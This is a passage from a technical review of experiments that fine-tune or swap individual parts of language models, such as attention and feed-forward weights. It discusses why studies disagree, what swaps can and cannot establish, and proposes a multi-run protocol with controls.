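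| Parts trained | Qwen3.5-0.8B, GSM8K | Falcon-H1-0.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29.7 | 38.3 |
| attention | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| feed-forward | 38.3 | 50.8 |
| recurrent | 14.8 | 46.9 |
| attention and feed-forward | 14.8 | 49.2 |
| all three | 37.5 | 50.4 |

Training only attention scored highest in both models. This meant training 1.08 million weights in Qwen and 2.21 million in Falcon, against 5.31 million for the feed-forward layers in each. Its lead over training only the feed-forward layers was just 1.6 points in Qwen and 4.7 in Falcon, and Borobia and colleagues ran each condition once, on at most 256 problems, where a single score has a standard error of about 3 points. The results support attention-only training as a way to train fewer weights, but they don't show that it is clearly better.

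Training only the recurrent components helped in Falcon, though less than the other options, but halved the score in Qwen. These components also move information between tokens, so that role alone doesn't seem to explain why attention trained well. Borobia's team attributes the difference between the models to their layouts, because a change to Qwen's recurrent layers alters the input to everything that follows, whereas Falcon's two branches read the same input.

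Training only Qwen's attention layers or only its feed-forward layers raises its GSM8K score by 9 or 10 points, but training both together lowers it by 15. The same combination also gave very low GSM8K scores after training on code or conversation, so the problem isn't specific to one training set. Borobia and colleagues suspect that the two parts develop incompatible changes while the recurrent layers stay frozen and can't adjust. Consistent with this, training all three kinds of component avoids the drop. The other reported benchmarks are multiple-choice and barely moved, so the model may instead have lost the ability to write out a solution or state its answer properly. Reading its answers would help distinguish these explanations.

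### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that a simple count of results for and against attention would mean little.

| Study | Main task | Trainable weights, attention / feed-forward | Learning rate | Which learned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and Wu, 32B | long mathematical solutions | 4.1 billion / not run alone | $10^{-5}$ | not tested |
| Peng and colleagues | theorems | not run alone / LoRA | $10^{-5}$ | not tested |
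| Thinking Machines, 8B | instructions, reasoning | 0.25 / 0.24 billion | best of several | feed-forward |
| Zhu and colleagues, OneVision | questions about images | 0.82 / 5.70 billion | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | feed-forward |
| Borobia and colleagues, Qwen | word problems | 1.08 / 5.31 million | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | no clear difference |

Zhu's feed-forward group had seven times as many trainable weights as the attention group, which could explain why it learned more. Size can't explain the result at Thinking Machines, where the numbers of trainable weights matched. Capacity probably didn't matter in Borobia's experiment either, because a larger component has less of an advantage when there is little to learn. Thinking Machines cites earlier work suggesting that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit per token. At the maximum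 length of 1,024 tokens each, Borobia's 2,000 examples would have contained about 2 million bits, roughly what the attention corrections in Qwen could store, and real GSM8K solutions are far shorter than that maximum.

Only Thinking Machines tried several learning rates for each component. It found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full training, so Peng's rate of $10^{-5}$ looks low. Borobia's is twenty times higher. Using a single rate can also favour one component. Zhu's team used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for LLaVA-OneVision, where attention trailed the feed-forward layers by about 6 points, and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for Qwen2.5-VL, where it trailed by only 1.6 (16.1 against 17.7). Perhaps attention needs a higher rate when it trains alone, but Qwen2.5-VL also started with better scores and had less left to learn, which could also explain the smaller gap.

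Borobia's result comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters, in which attention makes up about 5% of the weights and recurrent components do some of the same work. It may not hold for an ordinary transformer like Qwen-7B. The starting model also matters. In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, an instruction-tuned model scored between 83.8% and 86.5% on GSM8K regardless of where the corrections were placed, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference. Thinking Machines started its reinforcement learning runs from a base model, which has more room to improve.

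Feed-forward layers do best on tasks where the model must absorb new content, such as document recall. This agrees with Ndubuaku's finding that models without feed-forward layers have the most trouble predicting tokens when the context offers little help. A broad instruction dataset probably contains many such tokens, and log loss counts all of them, while GSM8K requires only simple arithmetic and a correct final answer. The kind of task could therefore explain why training only attention works badly on Thinking Machines' instruction data and well on Borobia's word problems. It doesn't explain the MATH result, where the feed-forward layers learned more even though only correct answers counted.

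The instruction-data result is also not a direct test of instruction following, since a model can get better at predicting the wording of good answers without following requests more reliably. The evidence on code is even weaker. Borobia's models solved at most one HumanEval problem in any condition, and the three-problem difference in *Rethinking Adapter Placement* is far too small to show an advantage for attention.

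## What a swap can and cannot establish

Researchers usually want to conclude from a swap that the new version of a part is sufficient for a gain, is necessary for it, does nothing, or stores the skill. Sufficiency is the easiest to defend, and a swap alone never justifies concluding that a part stores the skill.

### When a part is enough

If putting fine-tuned attention weights into a chat model raises its score by more than noise can explain, those weights are enough to produce that much of the gain when combined with the chat model's other weights. A poor fit between the old and new weights is unlikely to explain the rise, because it would normally lower the score. The mathematics gain in Qwen-7B-chat from the sequential recipe's attention weights is a sound result of this kind.

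Even if swapping in the fine-tuned attention weights raises the score, other parts of the model may be enough to raise it too, as with the overlapping blocks of layers after consistency training. The gain may also depend mostly on the old weights, since the same attention matrices would probably add nothing to a model that had never learned arithmetic. And the score may have risen for a reason other than improved skill, such as the model stating its final answer more clearly.

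### When a part is necessary

Reversion tests whether the SFT model's score depends on its new attention weights. If restoring the old attention weights lowers the score, the new ones are necessary, but they may not contain any new skill. The score could drop only because the old weights don't work well with the model's other weights.

A toy model makes this concrete. It takes a vector $x$ of two numbers and multiplies it by a matrix $P$ and then by a matrix $Q$. In model 1, both matrices are the identity $I$, which changes nothing. In model 2, $P$ is a rotation $R$ and $Q$ is the reverse rotation:

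$$Q_1P_1x = x, \qquad Q_2P_2x = R^{-1}Rx = x, \qquad Q_1P_2x = Rx, \qquad Q_2P_1x = R^{-1}x$$

Both complete models return $x$ unchanged. If $R$ is a quarter turn, the mixed models turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$. If the task is to return the input, the complete models score 100% and the mixed models score 0%. The interaction formula then gives 200 points, the largest value possible, even though model 2 can do nothing that model 1 can't.

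Rescaling causes a similar problem, and it can happen across the boundary that Xu and colleagues chose. Doubling the normalisation scales before an attention step and halving its q, k and v matrices leaves the function it computes unchanged. But if a swap combines the halved matrices with the original scales, the queries, keys and values are all half as large. The dot products of queries and keys then fall to a quarter, so attention spreads more evenly over the text. Rotations can also cancel between the v and o matrices of a single head, which Xu's swap keeps together but Shao and Wu's swap separates.

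The idea of co-adaptation comes from Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They trained eight-layer image classifiers on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet. Then they froze the first few layers, gave the layers above them new random weights, and retrained those upper layers on the same images. The frozen layers had already been trained for this task, so they were suited to it. Yet accuracy fell below the original 62.5% when the researchers froze the first three to six layers, with the largest drops at four and five. The drop disappeared when they let the lower layers keep learning too. They concluded that neighbouring layers had developed "fragile co-adapted features" that the upper layers couldn't rediscover alone.

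This control let them separate the causes of the accuracy drop in a real transfer, where the frozen layers came from a network trained on the other 500 categories. With three to five frozen layers, most of the drop came from broken co-adaptation. With six or seven, most of it came from features that were too specific to the old categories. None of the language-model swaps described so far includes a control like this. A swap is also more disruptive than this kind of transfer, because no layers are retrained afterwards to work with the swapped weights.

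### How well related models mix

The usual reply is that a model and its fine-tuned versions stay close enough to exchange parts. In the toy model, a rotation of 5 degrees instead of 90 would cause an error of less than 9% of the length of the hybrid's output. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in the same basin, a region of low loss, and closer together than models trained from random weights, which end up in different basins. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), calls starting from the same pretrained model the most important reason that language models can be merged.

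Researchers test this by moving in a straight line from one set of weights $\theta_1$ to another, $\theta_2$, and measuring how far the loss $L$ rises on the way:

$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} L\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)\big]$$

Results on language tasks are less consistent. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models with the same pretrained start may end up in a few different basins instead of one. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barrier between fine-tuned language models grows with training time, although with LoRA it stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overfitted models. As far as Xu's paper describes, its models were trained without LoRA's restriction, so they may have moved further apart.

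Swapping weights between models without a shared starting point requires undoing the rotations first. Li (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, jointly learns transformations for both models that leave each model's function unchanged and lower the loss barrier along the straight line between their weights. On Wikipedia text, this brought the barrier close to zero. The kind of difference in the toy example therefore also occurs, in a more complex form, between large transformers.

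A low barrier is only indirect evidence about swaps, however. Halfway between the two toy models, with a quarter turn between them, the product of the averaged matrices is

$$\frac{I + R^{-1}}{2}\cdot\frac{I + R}{2} = \frac{2I + R + R^{-1}}{4} = \frac{I}{2}$$

because $R$ and $R^{-1}$ cancel at 90 degrees. The averaged model returns $x$ at half its length but in the right direction, and a normalisation step would repair even that. The swapped models return something at right angles to it. Averaging moves both matrices together, while a swap moves one all the way and leaves the other behind, so models that merge well can still make bad hybrids. The working hybrids of Jiang's and Bandarkar's teams are more direct evidence that fine-tuned relatives can exchange parts.

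### When a part seems to do nothing

If inserting a part leaves the score unchanged, the part may contain nothing useful, or the receiving model may be unable to use what it contains. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) gives a clear example. Parra trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly or machine code, and scored them by how well their internal states predict brain activity in people reading sentences, measured as a correlation $r$.

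Copying all twelve layers of the story model into a code model didn't raise the code model's correlation. At the layer Parra measured, the Python, C and machine-code models stayed near $r = 0.07$, and the assembly model fell to $-0.01$. When Parra also copied the story model's token and position embeddings, copying four layers was enough to bring every code model to the story model's level of 0.114. From the first experiment alone, one might have concluded that the layers contributed nothing.

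Replacing a single layer, or just the embeddings, significantly changed only two of 360 measurements, both in the machine-code model and in opposite directions. Parra does not conclude that single layers contribute nothing, because a transplanted layer receives inputs whose coordinates and normalisation statistics differ from those it was trained with. The transplant might work with a stitch, a small layer trained to translate between the two models. The study used one donor and one receiver for each kind of code.

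Qwen-7B-chat and its SFT versions are much more closely related than these models, so a null result from swapping their weights is stronger evidence, but it can still be misleading. Putting the sequential recipe's new non-attention weights into the chat model barely improves its GSM8K score, yet putting the old ones back into the SFT model lowers that model's score by 6.3 points.

Reverting a part of the model can also have little effect even when that part matters, because another part can do the same job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which disabling one attention layer makes another compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads, across several model families and on ordinary pretraining text. They compare a head's direct contribution to the correct next token's score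 with how much the score drops when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score drops by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

The compensation is partial and very uneven, and for some tokens the model does better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the compensation comes from the final normalisation, which doesn't require another head to take over. A head that supports the correct answer usually lengthens the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies the remaining contributions.

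Redundancy can make a large removal less harmful than a small one. Researchers have identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that help it choose which of two names correctly finishes a sentence. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with outputs from a different prompt. This reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by less than replacing only those 26 did. Some of the 26 are backup heads, which seem unimportant until the main heads are removed.

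Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace such cases to an interaction term, which has the same four-part formula as in a two-part swap. Restoring a component's signal in a corrupted run measures its effect without the interaction, while corrupting the signal in a clean run includes the interaction. The two tests can therefore rank components very differently, with a rank correlation as low as 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium. With more than two components, every pair and larger group can have its own interaction, which testing components one at a time doesn't reveal.

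Also, a swap tests whether the model needs the change to its attention weights, not whether it needs attention. Putting the old attention weights back into the sequential model hardly lowers its HumanEval score, but deleting attention would leave the model unable to write code at all.

### The place of a change and the place of an ability

Even clear evidence that a part of the model is sufficient and necessary for a skill doesn't show that the part stores it. The best-known evidence for this comes from work on editing facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the layers that seem to hold a fact are the best ones to edit. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it completed correctly.

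To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name in a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model lost the answer, then restored the clean internal states in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. To edit the fact, they used ROME, which rewrites the down matrix of one feed-forward layer to make the model give a chosen false answer.

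Tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits went 99% of the way to full success on average, and facts with stronger traces there were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13).

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model recall them from the noisy prompt used in tracing. Tracing helped most with the noisy prompt, where it explained another 3% of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others, writing that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing shows where information travels during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. The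 experiments cover short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so the results may differ for other abilities.

Later work mostly strengthens the point. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) trained one module in one layer at a time, and nearly all of the 160 possible choices in Llama 3 8B could learn 1,000 new facts almost perfectly. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthful answering in Alpaca-7B. An earlier method had selected 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and its simple edits worked far better on these heads than on random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They then tested 24 random heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone was as effective as fine-tuning across the whole model.

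Location does matter for some purposes. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that edits to the components that look up a fact are more robust than edits to the components that output-based tracing tends to select, which later extract the fact for the answer. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared corrections confined to layers chosen by a causal analysis with corrections in every layer, and found mixed results across five model families.

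In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-410M on GSM8K and copied internal signals from the fine-tuned model into the original to find which components accounted for the improvement. LoRA corrections in the layers with the best-ranked attention heads then did slightly worse (loss 1.310) than corrections with the same number of trainable weights in random layers (1.278) or spread over all layers (1.227). The comparison is slightly biased against localisation because Asiaee chose the layers using only the heads' scores, although feed-forward blocks were also among the highest-ranked components.

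A component swap avoids one of these problems. Wang and Veitch searched for an edit that worked at each location, and a long enough search will find one at many locations. A swap copies the change that training made, so it provides evidence about where that training run made it. But the change may only give the model access to an ability that lies elsewhere. Suppose the old feed-forward layers can already add two numbers, and fine-tuning trains attention to fetch the right numbers from a word problem. Swapping in the fine-tuned attention weights would reproduce the whole gain, even though the model still needs the feed-forward layers to do the addition.

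The result also comes from only one pair of checkpoints. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changes the mechanisms behind a task, so a map of them made before training is a poor guide to the next update. The sequential recipe would support the conclusion that this run's changes to attention, combined with the old weights, are enough to produce two-thirds of the GSM8K gain. Showing that mathematical ability is located in attention would require much more evidence.

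### When the score changes and the skill does not

All these inferences depend on the score measuring the skill, and the models that Xu and colleagues trained on one kind of data give good reason to doubt that it does. The last column shows T-Eval Instruct, the tool-calling test.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | T-Eval Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (chat model) | 50.3 | 6.8 | 67.6 |
| code | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
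| mathematics | 71.8 | 27.8 | 0.3 |
| tool use | 16.1 | 0.1 | 44.1 |
| dialogue | 54.5 | 0.0 | 64.0 |

Code training cuts the MATH score from 6.8% to 0.0%, which on the full test of 5,000 problems is a drop from about 340 correct answers to at most two. Xu and colleagues treat drops like this as dataset bias, in which training for one task harms another. Such bias may explain part of the drop, since the same model also loses 16 points on GSM8K. But the model still solves a third of the GSM8K problems, and MATH includes some easy questions, so one would expect it to get more than two right.

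The dialogue model's scores make it even less likely that the MATH zeros reflect a loss of mathematical ability. Its MATH score also falls to 0.0%, but its GSM8K score rises by 4 points. MATH graders often require the final answer in a set form, such as a LaTeX box, and a model that stops using that form scores zero however well it reasons. The zeros probably include many answers that the grader couldn't parse. Changing the code model's system prompt to "You are a programmer" raises its HumanEval score from 56.1% to 60.4% but leaves MATH at 0.0%, so the default prompt isn't the cause.

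Format and skill are harder to separate on the tool-calling test, because producing a call in the requested form is part of the task. The mathematics model's score falls from 67.6 to 0.3 on this test, but only from 66.5 to 30.3 on the "Understand" portion of T-Eval. This suggests that the model lost some, but not all, of its knowledge about tools.

Answer format can also make a skill look more localised than it is. Asiaee measured gains by the probability of the reference answer followed by the token that ends the text. On MMLU, copying the signals of five of the 408 components recovered 93% of the gain from fine-tuning. But the end token accounted for 89% of that gain, so the copied signals mostly made the model more likely to stop after the answer. The fine-tuned model answered 23.9% of the questions correctly, which is no better than guessing.

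On GSM8K, where the end token made up only 6% of the gain, five components recovered 34% and sixteen recovered 69%. The change that spread over more components was the one that involved writing out a solution. (Asiaee's model solved only 3.5% of the GSM8K problems after fine-tuning, so even this is mainly a result about imitating worked solutions.)

A swap should therefore report two numbers for each test:

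$$\text{score} = P(\text{readable answer}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{readable answer})$$

A hybrid's score can rise from 40% to 60% because its reasoning improved, or because the share of readable answers rose from 50% to 75% while accuracy on those answers stayed at 80%.

### A protocol for a better experiment

A stronger version of the Qwen-7B-chat experiment would start with three training runs that differ only in random seed, to show whether attention accounts for a similar share of the gain each time.

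The researcher divides the weights into five parts: embeddings, attention, feed-forward layers, normalisation scales and output head. Each part can come from the chat model or the SFT model, which gives $2^5 = 32$ models, including the two originals. Testing them all measures every interaction among the parts and shows whether an effect that Xu's split assigns to "everything else" comes from the feed-forward layers. All fine-tuning runs share the same chat model, so three runs give $3 \times 31 = 93$ models besides the chat model.

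Swapping a random set of weights of the same size provides a control for the attention swap. In Qwen-7B, the feed-forward step of a layer holds twice as many weights as its attention step, so 12 attention steps and 10 feed-forward steps from randomly chosen layers are as large as all 32 attention steps. Choosing whole steps keeps matched matrices together, so the control is no more likely to break than the attention swap. The remaining steps are together as large as all 32 feed-forward steps, so each draw also provides a control for the feed-forward swap. If attention were no different from a random set of the same size, it would beat all 19 random draws by chance about one time in twenty. Nineteen draws with two hybrids each, in three runs, make 114 models. The researcher should also record how much fine-tuning changed each set's weights, because sets of equal size can change by very different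 amounts.

One control combines the attention weights from one SFT run with all the other weights from another. This is the nearest equivalent to Yosinski's control, because both sets of weights have learned the task but were not trained together. Three runs allow six such pairs. If MoI's pairs still solved about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems, its fine-tuned attention weights would need fine-tuned non-attention weights, but not the exact ones they trained with. That would be evidence against a mismatch specific to each run, though a shift that every run makes in the same direction could still explain the failed hybrids. If the pairs failed, co-adaptation would be the likely explanation.

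The researcher applies 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the fine-tuning change, choosing the percentage separately for the attention weights and the other weights. Four of the 25 combinations are already in the set of 32, so each run needs 21 new models, or 63 across the three runs. Shrinking both changes together would test whether MoI's interaction is large only because its weights changed more. The same models would supply the control that TAIA lacked, a small change that doesn't favour attention.

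For each run, the researcher takes both hybrids, one with new attention weights and one with new non-attention weights, and briefly trains only their normalisation scales on ordinary text without mathematics or code. If a failed hybrid recovers, mismatched scales were at least part of the problem, and the hybrid already had the new skill. The chat model and the SFT models need the same training, because it might improve any model. That makes ten retrained models, three from each of the three runs and one from the chat model.

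| Test | What it helps rule out | Models to score |
|---|---|---|
| chat model | (baseline) | 1 |
| all combinations, three runs | an effect of another part, or of one lucky run | 93 |
| random swaps | any set of this size would do | 114 |
| donor from another run | a mismatch peculiar to each run | 6 |
| partial changes | larger weight changes as the whole explanation | 63 |
| retrained normalisation | mismatched scales | 10 |
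| total | | 287 |

Every model should get separate scores for format, instruction following and correctness. The format score is how often the grader finds an answer. To score correctness, a more lenient grader or a person reads the answers that the usual grader rejected. Instruction following needs its own prompts, such as those in IFEval. A larger coding test should accompany HumanEval. With 287 models, some differences will look significant by chance, so the researcher should choose the main comparisons in advance. The researcher should also keep the result for every question so that paired tests are possible.

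Three of the models need full training, and ten need a brief adjustment. The rest are made by copying or averaging weights, so most of the work is in running the tests. Comparing MoI with the sequential recipe would take six full training runs and 572 models, since the two recipes share the chat model and its retrained version. It would take much less work to start with one recipe and 16 models: the chat model, three SFT models, their six two-part hybrids, and six models that combine attention weights from one SFT run with non-attention weights from another. For MoI, testing these 16 would show whether the hybrids' failure repeats across runs, and whether new attention weights work with new non-attention weights from a different run.
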